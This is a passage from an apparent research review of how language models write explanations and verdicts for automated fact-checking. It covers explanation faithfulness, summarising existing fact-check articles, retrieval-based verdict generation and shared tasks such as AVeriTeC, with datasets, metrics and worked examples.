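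In the other test, the model received these corrupted explanations, with words such as "true" and "refuted" masked, and had to fill in the label. Its accuracy was 57.3 per cent, against 97.1 per cent with the explanations that human annotators had written for the dataset. On the corrupted texts, accuracy was only 17.2 per cent for true claims, compared with 73.4 per cent for false ones. Masking probably contributed to this gap, because it removed most of the words that pointed to the label from supporting texts but left words such as "hoax" in refuting texts.

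The three accuracy figures for the corrupted explanations (overall, for true claims and for false ones) imply that about 29 per cent of the claims were true, so a program that always answered "refuted" would be right about 71 per cent of the time. LLaDA after the longest delay, and Llama in either order, did little better or slightly worse than that. LLaDA did much worse with the corrupted explanations, which is strong evidence that a bad explanation can lead a model to the wrong label. The human explanations are weaker evidence that good reasoning improves labels, because annotators wrote them to justify the correct label.

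The experiments show two of the failures in the table of designs. LLaDA usually defended a wrong label when it had to explain one, and it chose worse labels when it had to rely on its own flawed text. But the study used only one small diffusion model, gave it good evidence, and ran each test once. Most deployed language models write from left to right, and many reason at length before they answer, so refinement drift may not affect them in the same way.

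### Making explanations more faithful

Some researchers have tried to correct the text after a model has written it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, were concerned with faithfulness to the evidence. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo explain political claims that required several pieces of evidence, and then used four copies of a language model, called agents, to revise each explanation:

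1. One "debater" looks for errors with the help of a list of nine types, such as misattributed names and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. A second debater looks for errors without the list.
2. Each debater reads the other's criticisms and revises its own.
3. A "judge" checks whether the two now agree, and if they don't, the debate continues up to a fixed limit.
4. A "refiner" rewrites the explanation using the final criticisms.

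One claim was that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy had written a list of jokes about a nation "founded by geniuses but run by idiots". Web forums credited the jokes to a man named Fritz Edmunds. The error list includes "Fritz Foxworthy" as an example of a misattributed name.

Human annotators checked 20 explanations from each method and judged six of the debated explanations faithful, compared with four of the originals. Total errors fell from 25 to 17, which is somewhat stronger evidence that the debate helped. Asking one model to criticise and revise its own work left the number of faithful explanations at four and raised the number of errors to 32. GPT-4 Turbo, used as an automatic judge, missed nearly all of these problems and gave every method an average of at least 4.7 out of 5.

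These results are for an older model, but the newer models Ghafoor and colleagues tested still gave unsound reasons for some correct labels. Debate also does not make the explanation more faithful to the model, and may make it less so, because the refiner changes the reasons without changing the label.

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, worked on faithfulness to the model. Their method, CLUE, explains why a model is unsure of its label when its sources conflict. It starts by measuring the uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the three labels "supports", "refutes" and "neutral":

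u(X) = −Σ P(y | X) × ln P(y | X)

If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the uncertainty is about 0.11. If they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it is about 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10.

CLUE then uses the model's attention weights to find pairs of phrases that the model connects strongly, either between the claim and a source or between two sources. Another language model marks each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE prompts the original model with the three strongest pairs to write a label, followed by an explanation of how these agreements and conflicts affect its confidence. A second version of CLUE also reduces the model's attention to all other words while it writes. Attention weights therefore guide the explanation instead of serving as the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, describes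 highlighted phrases as a bridge between the input and the model's answer.

Sun and colleagues tested the explanations by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into the input and measuring how much each one changed the model's uncertainty. A faithful explanation should mention the inserted words that changed it most. Across three models and two datasets, the correlation between mention and change was between −0.03 and −0.13 for ordinary prompting, so those explanations tended slightly to mention the words that mattered less. For the second version of CLUE it was between 0.02 and 0.10, which is better but still weak, so the explanations still mostly failed to reflect what drove the uncertainty.

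Twelve people also ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from ordinary prompting and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. They ranked a CLUE explanation first for overall quality 68 per cent of the time, but random ranking would have done so 67 per cent of the time because CLUE supplied two of the three explanations. CLUE's lead over chance was larger for avoiding repetition and irrelevant material, at 76 per cent, and for helpfulness, at 73 per cent.

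The version that scored higher for faithfulness ranked slightly lower for overall quality. Its explanations kept closer to the extracted phrases, some of which were fragments, which may have made the text less natural. CLUE also requires access to a model's internal weights, so outsiders can't apply it to closed commercial models. It covers only uncertainty from conflicting evidence, but a model may also be unsure because it has too little evidence or because the evidence contradicts what it learned in training.

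## Summarising a fact-check that already exists

Researchers first treated verdict production as a summarisation task. The system receives a claim and a fact-checking article about it, and writes a short verdict. Sites such as PolitiFact and Full Fact publish both the article and the verdict, so researchers can collect thousands of training examples without writing any themselves. The task is also easier than checking a claim from scratch, because a professional has already found and weighed the evidence. The system only has to find the parts of the article that settle the claim and state them briefly.

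### Choosing four sentences

Atanasova and colleagues took this approach in 2020 with LIAR-PLUS, the PolitiFact dataset that includes the oil-spill claim. After they removed very short articles, the dataset had 10,146 claims for training, 1,278 for adjusting the settings and 1,255 for testing. The average article has 39 sentences and 904 words, while the average human-written verdict has four sentences and 89 words.

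Their system was extractive, so it had to learn which sentences to copy. But journalists reword their articles when they summarise them, and nothing in LIAR-PLUS marks the right sentences. The researchers therefore created the training targets with ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words and word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each score combines precision p, the share of the system's text that matches, with recall r, the share of the reference that matches:

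F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

If a 100-word extract shares 40 words with an 80-word verdict, precision is 0.4, recall is 0.5 and the ROUGE-1 F1 score is 0.44, or 44 out of 100.

For each article, a program greedily picked four sentences, at each step adding the one that most improved the ROUGE-2 score against the human verdict. It never reconsidered earlier choices, so it may have missed the best set of four.

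One claim was that the Milwaukee County bus system has "among the highest fares in the nation". The human verdict compares its cash fare of $2.25 with fares of up to $4 elsewhere, and adds that regular riders with a card pay $1.75, which is about average. The four selected sentences contain the claim itself, the $1.75 fare, the fact that nine cities charge more than $2.25, and the highest fare, Nashville's $4. They leave out the comparison with the average but still give evidence against the claim.

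The researchers then trained DistilBERT, a compact language model that analyses text instead of writing it. For each sentence i, the model gives a probability p_i that the sentence belongs in the verdict. Training reduces a penalty called cross-entropy, where y_i is 1 for the four target sentences and 0 for the rest:

H(p, y) = −Σ [y_i × ln p_i + (1 − y_i) × ln(1 − p_i)]

A target sentence with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the penalty, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. After training, the system copies out the four sentences with the highest probabilities.

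A second version learned to choose the sentences and the veracity label together, which makes it a joint model. Its loss L is a weighted sum of two penalties, one for the explanation (E) and one for the label (F):

L = γ × H(p_E, y_E) + η × H(p_F, y_F)

The best weights were γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. They brought the two penalties to roughly the same size, so the ratio doesn't mean that the explanation mattered nine times as much. The table gives the ROUGE scores on the test claims.

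| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four sentences of the article | 28.1 | 7.0 | 24.4 |
| Model trained on explanations only | 35.7 | 13.5 | 31.6 |
| Joint model | 35.1 | 12.9 | 30.9 |
| Best extraction (the target sentences) | 43.6 | 22.2 | 39.3 |

The model trained only on explanations closed about half of the ROUGE-1 gap between copying the opening sentences and the best extraction, which itself scored only 43.6. More than 70 per cent of the words in the human verdicts occur in the article, but far fewer of the word pairs do, which limits any system that can only copy.

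On PolitiFact's six ratings, a classifier that read the article had a macro F1 of 0.313, and the jointly trained model had 0.323. With 1,255 claims, a difference this small could easily be chance. A classifier that read the human verdict instead of the article scored much higher, at 0.443. The article contains all the evidence, but the verdict also reflects the journalist's judgement of which evidence matters. A classifier that read only the four target sentences scored 0.300, so the sentences closest to the journalist's wording omitted some of what the label depended on.

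### When the better explanation scores lower

Human annotators preferred the joint model's explanations to those of the model trained only on explanations, even though the joint model's ROUGE scores were lower. They ranked explanations for 40 claims, with 1 as the best rank. For covering the important points, the joint model's average rank was 1.68, compared with 1.89 for the explanation-only model and 1.48 for the human verdicts. For overall quality, the joint model averaged 1.90 and the explanation-only model 2.03, though agreement between the annotators was low.

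In another test, annotators read only the explanation and decided whether the claim was true or false. Both annotators chose the right answer for 40 per cent of the human verdicts, 30 per cent of the joint model's explanations and 24 per cent of the other model's. The joint model's lead is about five explanations out of 80. The annotators contradicted each other on 47 per cent of the human verdicts, probably in part because ratings such as "half true" don't fit a choice between true and false.

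ROUGE can reward the worse explanation when the reference text is itself poor. Marco Rubio, then running for the Senate, claimed that more than half of over 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The human verdict in LIAR-PLUS, used as the reference, restates this claim and gives no finding. The model trained only on explanations also did little more than repeat the claim, so it scored higher than the joint model. The joint model gave the figure needed to check the claim, 699,924 cancellations, which is slightly more than half.

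### Rewriting health explanations

Sentences copied from a fact-check article keep its technical vocabulary. In *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, Kotonya and Toni (2020) wanted explanations that people without medical knowledge could understand, so their system wrote new sentences.

The PubHealth dataset has 11,832 claims, each with an article and an explanation. They were selected from 39,301 claims collected from five fact-checking sites, the health pages of the Associated Press and Reuters, and a site that reviews health journalism. Claims were kept if their articles used more than three terms from a list of about 7,000 health terms, and 141 different ratings were reduced to true, false, mixture and unproven. One claim is that children who watch at least 30 minutes of the cartoon "Peppa Pig" a day are 56 per cent more likely to develop autism. According to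 the explanation, neither the supposed Harvard study behind the claim nor the study's author exists.

Many of the other explanations don't explain a rating. The Associated Press and Reuters supplied 4,103 of the claims, or 35 per cent. These claims are headlines, which Kotonya and Toni assumed to be true because the publishers were reputable, and each "explanation" is a summary of the news story. For a headline about families telling American lawmakers of deaths from the drug heparin, the explanation is a sentence about one man's testimony. A model trained on such pairs learns to summarise news, not to explain why a claim is true.

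Kotonya and Toni's system ranks an article's sentences by similarity to the claim. A network already trained to summarise newspaper articles then writes the explanation from the ranked sentences and the claim. The method is both extractive and abstractive because the network learns to select sentences as well as to write new ones. Kotonya and Toni trained one version on PubHealth and another on an equal number of articles from outside it.

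On 1,183 test claims, the health-trained version had a ROUGE-1 score of 32.3, the general version 31.4 and the article's first three sentences 29.0. The best possible extraction scored 39.2. The margin over the opening sentences was smaller than on LIAR-PLUS, probably because many of the articles are news stories, which put the main point first.

The higher score did not guarantee a better explanation. One false claim was that, under Obamacare, Medicare covers patients aged 76 and over only if their own primary care doctor admits them to hospital. The general version correctly wrote that nothing in the law requires this. The health-trained version wrote that the law "does not require Medicare to admit patients" after they pay a deductible, and added a confused remark about age limits. Because ROUGE captures only part of an explanation's quality, Kotonya and Toni also devised measures of coherence.

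Researchers kept using PubHealth after large language models arrived. In an experiment in *Tell Me Why* (2024), such models write an explanation from the claim and a summary of its context.

### Selecting by the claim, then rewriting

Russo and colleagues conducted the most systematic study of the summarisation approach in 2023, using two datasets. LIAR++ contains the 6,451 entries left after they cleaned LIAR-PLUS. They restored the sentences that name PolitiFact's rating, since these are part of a real verdict. FullFact contains 1,838 items from the charity Full Fact, dating from 2010 to 2021.

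Most of the articles were too long for the language models of the time, which accepted 512 or 1,024 tokens. In LIAR++, 98 per cent of articles exceeded the lower limit and 54 per cent the higher. The figures for FullFact were 66 and 24 per cent. Something had to be cut, and the researchers compared three ways of doing it:

- Truncation keeps the beginning or the end of the article.
- LexRank keeps the sentences most central to the article, those that resemble many of its other sentences.
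- Claim-driven selection keeps the sentences most similar to the claim.

The claim-driven method uses SBERT, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. If c is the claim's vector and s the sentence's, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(c, s) = (c · s) / (|c| × |s|)

When the selected sentences themselves served as the verdict, claim-driven selection scored higher than LexRank or truncation. On LIAR++, its ROUGE-1 score was 39.3, compared with 37.3 for LexRank and 34.7 for truncation. On FullFact, it scored 30.0, compared with 26.7 for LexRank and 25.8 for truncation. Material about the claim occurs throughout these articles, so cutting them at a fixed point loses some of it.

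In the full pipeline, a summarisation model rewrote the selected sentences. The researchers tried four models, with and without fine-tuning, and with and without the claim in the input. Including the different ways of selecting sentences and generating text, they tested 960 combinations.

One of their examples is the claim that Covid-19 vaccinations had caused 1,400 deaths and a million injuries in the UK. Full Fact's verdict was that these were events reported after vaccination, "not necessarily because of it". The sentences closest to the claim only identified who had made it and confirmed that just over 1,470 deaths had followed a vaccination. A reader who saw only these would probably conclude that the claim was right. The rewritten verdict explained that a death reported after a vaccination does not prove that the vaccine caused it. But it also wrongly called the claim "technically correct",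 even though the claim blamed the vaccines.

Fine-tuning made the largest difference, raising the ROUGE-1 score of Pegasus, one of the summarisation models, from 26.7 to 46.3 on LIAR++. Adding the claim to the input raised the score further, to 47.6. The claim helped more on FullFact, where the score rose from 31.9 to 35.5. The PolitiFact articles in LIAR++ usually quote the claim more fully, so the model may already have had most of it. Without fine-tuning, copying the selected sentences worked better than rewriting them on LIAR++, and about as well on FullFact.

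Russo and colleagues also concluded that the selected sentences should stay in the order they appear in the article, because ranking them by similarity makes the text less coherent. The results only partly support this. Article order scored higher in five of eight comparisons, by up to 2.5 points, and similarity order scored higher in the other three, by less than one point.

### Two house styles

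The researchers then fine-tuned models on one site's verdicts and tested them on the other's. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for the version of Pegasus that accepts 1,024 tokens.

| Fine-tuning data | Tested on LIAR++ | Tested on FullFact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| The other site's verdicts | 24.4 | 28.6 |
| The same site's verdicts | 47.6 | 35.5 |
| Both sites' verdicts | 47.3 | 36.7 |

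Models trained on one site's verdicts and tested on the other's did little better than models without that training, and on LIAR++ they did worse. The researchers attribute this to style, since PolitiFact's verdicts usually restate the claim and end with the rating, while Full Fact's usually do neither. For example, given a Full Fact claim that university applications had fallen by 4 per cent, a model trained on PolitiFact explained the drop in two sentences and added "We rate this claim True". A model trained on Full Fact gave no rating for a PolitiFact claim about Muslim nations' response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

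A sound verdict can therefore score poorly because it follows another site's conventions. A poor verdict can also score well, since copying the claim raises the ROUGE score when the human verdict repeats it. Russo and colleagues did not ask people to judge the verdicts, so their explanation of the drop is based only on reading examples.

A single model trained on both datasets reproduced both styles. It did about as well as the specialised model on LIAR++ and slightly better on FullFact, where the extra PolitiFact examples may have made up for the small amount of data. This suggests that a newsroom could improve a model by training it on other organisations' articles, as long as the training data also includes enough of the newsroom's own.

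The fine-tuned models also occasionally wrote that they rated a statement false when it was true, because that sentence is so common in PolitiFact's verdicts. In preliminary tests, two models that could read much longer texts did worse, even on articles that exceeded the other models' 1,024-token limit.

### Eight languages

The datasets described so far are all in English. *EuroVerdict* (Russo, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), created with professional fact-checkers, covers German, Greek, English, Spanish, French, Italian, Polish and Romanian. Two native speakers for each language chose claims from Google's index of published fact-checks and wrote a new verdict for each from the article. They were asked to write a few neutral sentences that a reader could understand without seeing any picture or video involved. The dataset has 1,642 entries, and the average verdict ranges from 15 words in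 German to 52 in Romanian, so house style varies here too.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, in three ways. In the zero-shot setting, it received the claim, the article and an instruction to write at most three sentences using only the article. In the step-by-step setting, it first answered questions about the claim, the evidence and any exceptions, then chose a label and wrote the verdict. In the third, they fine-tuned the model on 1,152 of the entries. They tested each setting with the article in its original language and in English, using Google Translate, because the only evidence about a claim may be in another language.

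Fact-checkers rated the results from 1 to 5 on how similar they were to the human verdict, how understandable they were and how much they sounded like a proper verdict. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores and the average of the three ratings when the instructions were in English.

| Setting | ROUGE-1, original article | ROUGE-1, translated article | Rating, original article | Rating, translated article |
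|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 32.5 | 30.2 | 4.10 | 3.27 |
| Step by step | 27.0 | 25.8 | 3.73 | 2.68 |
| Fine-tuned | 38.7 | 33.6 | 4.26 | 3.16 |

Fine-tuning gave the highest scores, but Greek accounts for more than half of the average gain on original articles. Its ROUGE-1 score rose from 29.4 to 56.2, while Italian and Romanian hardly changed and Polish fell slightly. The fact-checkers rated the fine-tuned and zero-shot verdicts closer together than the ROUGE scores did, and with translated articles they rated the zero-shot verdicts higher. The zero-shot model may also have been at a disadvantage, because it was instructed to match the emotional tone of the claim, whereas the fact-checkers had written neutral verdicts.

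Russo and colleagues describe the effect of translation as slight, which fits the ROUGE scores. Evaluators' ratings fell much further, by about 0.8 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. Giving the instructions in the claim's own language recovered some of the loss, raising the fine-tuned model's rating with translated articles from 3.16 to 3.38. Part of the drop may come from the choice of claims, because the rated verdicts from original and translated articles covered different claims. The samples were probably small, as the published averages match what ratings of 17 and 23 verdicts would produce.

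Reasoning step by step made the verdicts worse. The researchers suggest that errors accumulated between steps, that the model chose different arguments from the fact-checkers, and that it sometimes answered in the wrong language. With the original articles, the model labelled 97 per cent of claims false, which the researchers count as success. But the instructions told it that the claim was misleading, and the fact-checkers had included only claims rated false, partly false or missing context. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* gives the labels for some of the languages. Of 190 English claims, 181 count as refuted and none as supported. Of the German claims, 109 count as refuted and 81 lack evidence or have conflicting evidence. EuroVerdict can therefore test how well a model explains why a claim is false, but not why one is true.

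### New claims have no article

All of these systems need a finished fact-check of the claim. By then the slow part of the work is done, and the fact-checker has often already published a short verdict. Summarisation can still produce that verdict in another language or house style, or help when people repeat an old claim.

Summarising can also turn archives of fact-checks into datasets. Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset*, collected 5,170 French and 3,555 German claims with their articles. Language models extracted the evidence from each article, sorted it into six types, such as expert testimony, official records and eyewitness accounts, and then wrote an explanation connecting the evidence to the label. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political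 Fact-Checking* (2025), a model summarised PolitiFact articles, given both the article and its rating. Annotators classed the summaries as faithful, slightly inaccurate, seriously inaccurate or hallucinated. The EuroVerdict researchers warn that giving a model the article reduces invented facts but does not eliminate them.

These methods don't help with a claim that no one has checked yet. The relevant facts may be spread across several documents, some of them about other matters, and no one has yet picked them out. EuroVerdict includes links to outside sources for each claim, about two on average, but its experiments don't use them because writing from such material is harder. Atanasova and colleagues had already proposed web pages as the next source for explanations in 2020. The later chapters of Russo's 2026 thesis also cover claims without a fact-checking article, for which the system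 has to retrieve the evidence itself.

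## Writing the verdict from retrieved evidence

For a claim that nobody has checked yet, a system can write the verdict by retrieval-augmented generation, searching for passages and then writing from them. If c is the claim, q the search query, S the collection and E the set of passages kept, the procedure has two lines:

E = select(c, search(q, S))

v ~ P(v | c, E)

The second line means that the model generates the verdict v from the claim and the retrieved passages E. The collection affects v only through E, so a document that the search misses cannot affect the verdict. The model can supply the missing information only from what it learned in training or by making something up.

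### From the claim to the text

People rarely post claims in a form that suits a search. Russo, Menini and colleagues' *Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking* (2024) gives the example of an angry post, with hashtags, claiming that 53 people in Gibraltar died within ten days of receiving Pfizer's vaccine. The researchers used a language model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, to reduce such posts to the bare factual statement. An evaluator checked 70 of these reductions and found three failures, all on posts that expressed an opinion. One post complained about having more teachers than necessary and called for better support for them. The model reduced it to a statement that the speaker believes in investing in teachers. This left out the claim about the number of teachers, so the search would look for the wrong thing and the verdict would probably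 address a claim that nobody made.

Searches work in several ways. Sparse retrieval matches the words of the query, usually with a formula called BM25 that also corrects for document length. Dense retrieval compares vectors, like the claim-driven selection of sentences from a fact-checking article. Hybrid retrieval combines the two. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, merge the ranked lists with this score for each document d:

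score(d) = Σ_L 1 / (60 + r_L(d))

Here r_L(d) is the position of document d in list L, counting from zero. A document that comes first in one list and tenth in the other scores 1/60 + 1/69, or 0.0312. A document that comes third in both scores 2/62, or 0.0323, and ranks higher because both searches place it near the top.

A single search can still miss part of the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues give the made-up example claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Three passages together support it: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so the search may miss it. A verdict that stays within the retrieved evidence could then say that the founder was born in Alder, but not that she was born in France.

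Sometimes the evidence text is missing from the collection itself. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, report that one team inspected the documents the organisers had supplied for 500 claims and found that, for 297 of the claims, the organisers' software had failed to extract the text of at least one document the human annotators had relied on.

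The system then has to decide which passages to keep, because the prompt has limited room. Pavlíček and colleagues allow at most eight. The system in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* discards documents that are not similar enough to the claim, but the model that measures similarity reads only the first 256 tokens, so the system may discard a long report that doesn't reach the claim's subject until page ten. Searching again can also make the evidence worse, since a new passage may replace an essential one that the system had already selected.

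The writing step can go wrong when irrelevant passages get through. One of Russo and colleagues' test claims was that, according to research, nearly half of people who catch Covid-19 develop depression afterwards. The study had surveyed 1,002 people in Bangladesh who had tested positive, and had not established whether the depression came before or after the infection. The ten retrieved passages included the right ones, but at least three came from a different fact-check, about long Covid. Llama 2 correctly wrote that the study had no comparison group, but added that, according to the study, people with depression may be more likely to have long-term symptoms after Covid-19. None of the passages supports this. The closest statement in them is roughly the reverse, that people may be at higher risk of mental health problems after recovering. The error probably came from the passages about long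 Covid.

A model can read the right passage correctly and still produce the wrong result. In one of Pavlíček and colleagues' cases, the claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model found the sentence that contradicts this and wrote in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it gave the label "supported". Because no passage backed that label, an automatic rule then changed it to "not enough information".

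### How much goes wrong after the search

Pavlíček and colleagues traced such errors by checking the same 293 claims against two kinds of collection. The small collections contained only evidence that human annotators had marked, so almost any search would find it. The full collections contained 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and 55 million passages from archived web pages. The main model was Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters.

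With the small collections, a single hybrid search retrieved all the marked evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted, and in 33 of these cases the complete evidence was in the prompt. The model gave that answer itself in 15 of the 33 cases. In the other 18 it chose a definite label and the automatic rules changed it. On the AVeriTeC claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points to 65 per cent, slightly below the 66 per cent that always answering "refuted" would score.

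With the full collections, accuracy fell by a further 17 to 29 points. More elaborate search procedures, some of which let the model plan its own queries, did not recover the loss. Developers would therefore gain from improving how models read evidence as well as how they search for it.

The study measured labels, not the quality of the written text, and the researchers had used the same claims to develop the system. When they resent 293 requests unchanged, the model gave a different label for 20 of them.

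### Learning from an article that won't be there

Unlike the source documents, a fact-checking article shows which facts the fact-checker considered decisive, but it doesn't exist yet when the system has to write its verdict. JustiLM, which Fengzhu Zeng and Wei Gao published in 2024, uses the article only as an extra training signal and writes its verdict from the claim and the documents it retrieves (*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*).

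Zeng and Gao tested writing verdicts from retrieved evidence on ExClaim, a benchmark they built from WatClaimCheck, an earlier dataset that links each fact-check to the documents the fact-checker consulted. They used the concluding paragraphs of the fact-checking articles as the verdicts. This gives the model human-written text to imitate without anyone having to write new verdicts. But journalists write conclusions for people who have just read the article, so a system that imitates them may refer to facts it hasn't introduced.

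The source documents are also messy. In a sample of 200 WatClaimCheck claims, each claim had between 2 and 94 sources, with a median of 6. The longest source had more than 148,000 words, and some sources contained only menus, cookie notices or payment requests.

JustiLM's main contribution was to make the task realistic, and later systems have improved on its output. QRAFT, in which several language-model agents draft a complete article, scored higher than JustiLM on automatic measures, but professional fact-checkers still preferred human-written articles. CheckThat! 2026 reused ExClaim as the test data for its article-writing task.

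### Gold and silver collections

Russo and colleagues tested how much performance depends on having a finished fact-check in the collection. They took claims from the charity Full Fact and used each in three styles: neutral, as Full Fact published it; rewritten like a social media post; and rewritten to express one of six emotions. The neutral test set had 174 claims.

The "gold" collection contained Full Fact's own articles. The "silver" collection contained only the sources that those articles linked to, excluding social networks and wherever the claim had come from. The researchers chose this design after working with about 20 professional fact-checkers, who said that they consult trusted sources instead of searching the open web. For the test claims, the silver collection held 672 documents, which the researchers cut into 9,983 chunks of up to 100 tokens.

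The table compares sparse, dense and hybrid retrieval with a fourth method, which uses a language model to turn the claim and the documents into vectors. It gives the percentage of claims for which each method ranked the right article first in the gold collection.

| Claim style | Sparse | Dense | Hybrid | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90.3 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 96.0 |
| Social media | 77.0 | 79.9 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
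| Emotional | 77.8 | 83.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 |

Informal wording hurt sparse retrieval most because that method depends on shared words. Reducing each post to its factual core before retrieval raised the sparse score on emotional claims to 83.5 per cent, but lowered the language-model retriever's score on social media claims to 91.4 per cent. A strong retriever may therefore lose useful context when another model simplifies the query.

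Retrieval from the silver collection was much harder. The researchers counted how often the ten retrieved chunks included at least one from the sources cited for that claim. With the gold collection, the language-model retriever found one for every claim. With the silver collection, it found one for 68.3 per cent of neutral claims, 65.2 per cent of social media claims and 63.7 per cent of emotional ones. For about a third of claims, then, the model had to write its verdict without any passage from the documents the fact-checker had used. Even one passage is often too few, since each article linked to four usable sources on average and each source may settle only part of the claim.

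The researchers prompted five open models from 2023 and 2024 to write verdicts of at most three sentences, use only the supplied context, match the style and emotion of the claim, and say so if they didn't know. They scored the verdicts with four automatic measures. ROUGE-L, this time computed against the context, and SummaC assess adherence. SummaC estimates, from 0 to 1, whether the context supports the verdict. BARTScore, their measure of faithfulness, is the average log-probability that another language model assigns to the verdict given the context. It is negative, and values closer to zero are better. A second BARTScore compares the verdict with the human-written one. The table gives averages over the three claim styles when each model received the top-ranked gold article.

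| Model and setup | ROUGE-L | SummaC | BARTScore, context | BARTScore, human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, zero-shot | 0.19 | 0.35 | −2.16 | −3.02 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2, zero-shot | 0.13 | 0.32 | −2.55 | −3.12 |
| Llama 2 7B, zero-shot | 0.16 | 0.32 | −2.12 | −2.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 0.05 | 0.30 | −3.21 | −3.54 |
| Llama 2 13B, zero-shot | 0.17 | 0.34 | −1.89 | −2.73 |
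| Llama 2 13B, one-shot | 0.16 | 0.32 | −2.31 | −2.90 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 0.10 | 0.39 | −2.08 | −2.59 |

Russo and colleagues conclude that larger models are more faithful and smaller ones adhere more closely to the context, but the evidence for both claims is weak. Only one model, Llama 2 13B, had more than 8 billion parameters, and with one example in the prompt, Llama 3 8B scored slightly better for faithfulness (−2.25 against −2.31). Mistral leads in adherence by 0.02 on one measure and 0.01 on the other.

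The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on about 200 examples of each style. They mixed irrelevant passages into the training prompts so that the model would learn to ignore them. In one example, passages about vaccines and the deaths of three presidents appear alongside others about cocaine use in England and Wales. The average scores hide a difference between neutral and emotional claims. On neutral claims, fine-tuning raised SummaC from 0.35 to 0.53 and BARTScore from −1.71 to −1.45. On emotional claims, SummaC stayed about the same and BARTScore worsened from −2.12 to −2.43. The fine-tuned model had learned to use sympathetic phrases, which have no counterpart in a fact-checking article.

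With silver chunks in place of gold ones, the zero-shot version of Llama 2 13B fell from 0.35 to 0.28 on SummaC and from −1.89 to −2.32 on BARTScore. The real loss may be larger, because these measures compare the verdict with the passages the model received, and a verdict that accurately condenses the wrong passages can still score well. The researchers read the silver verdicts and found most of them faithful and informative, but did not run a formal human evaluation.

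Three specialists in language processing compared pairs of verdicts from the gold collection on 72 claims, covering all six pairings of human-written, zero-shot, one-shot and fine-tuned texts. They preferred the zero-shot and one-shot verdicts for informativeness and overall effectiveness as an answer to the claim, and the human-written and fine-tuned ones for empathy. The zero-shot and one-shot verdicts' advantage in effectiveness shrank as the claims became more emotional.

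This doesn't mean that Llama 2 is a better fact-checker than Full Fact. The charity's verdicts sit above a full article, so they leave out detail that readers can find there. The judges also had to pick the verdict with more information supporting its stance, which favours longer texts, but they didn't have to check that information. On the depression claim, the zero-shot verdict ran to five sentences despite the limit of three, and the last one, about long-term symptoms, was unsupported. The fine-tuned verdict made the essential point in two sentences, both supported by the passages.

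### Questions, answers and a justification

AVeriTeC takes its claims from fact-checkers but rebuilds the evidence from the web. As Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe, the original dataset has 4,568 claims from 50 organisations, and the 2024 shared task added 1,215 newer ones. Annotators work in turns:

1. One takes the main claim from a fact-checking article and adds any context it needs to make sense alone.
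2. Another breaks the check into questions, answers them from web pages that existed before the claim, and chooses a label.
3. A third sees only the questions and answers, chooses a label independently and writes a justification.

If the two labels match, the evidence counts as sufficient. If they don't, new annotators repeat the second and third steps, and the claim is dropped if the labels still don't match. The person who writes the justification can't use reasoning from the fact-checking article, so the text depends only on the listed evidence.

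The software that Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) released with the original dataset predicts the label first, then uses a separate model to write the justification. Until 2026, the shared tasks put less emphasis on writing justifications.

| Year | Task | Written justification | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Text claims | Not required | 0.63 |
| 2025 | Text claims, open models only, under a minute per claim | Not on the leaderboard | 0.33 |
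| 2026 | Claims combining text and images | Required and scored separately | 0.55 |

The winning scores are not comparable, because the organisers changed the claims, the rules and the way they judged evidence. Changing the evidence measure alone can reorder the systems. In the 2025 results that *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reprints, the team with the highest score under the old measure (0.49) came last of the five listed under the new one (0.20).

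In *The Automated Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a language model scored each justification against the human-written one. The winning team, HUMANE, scored 0.56, and the organisers' baseline scored 0.13. Ranking the teams by justification score gives nearly the same order as ranking them by evidence score. This fits the idea that better evidence leads to better explanations, although the top teams also used the most powerful models.

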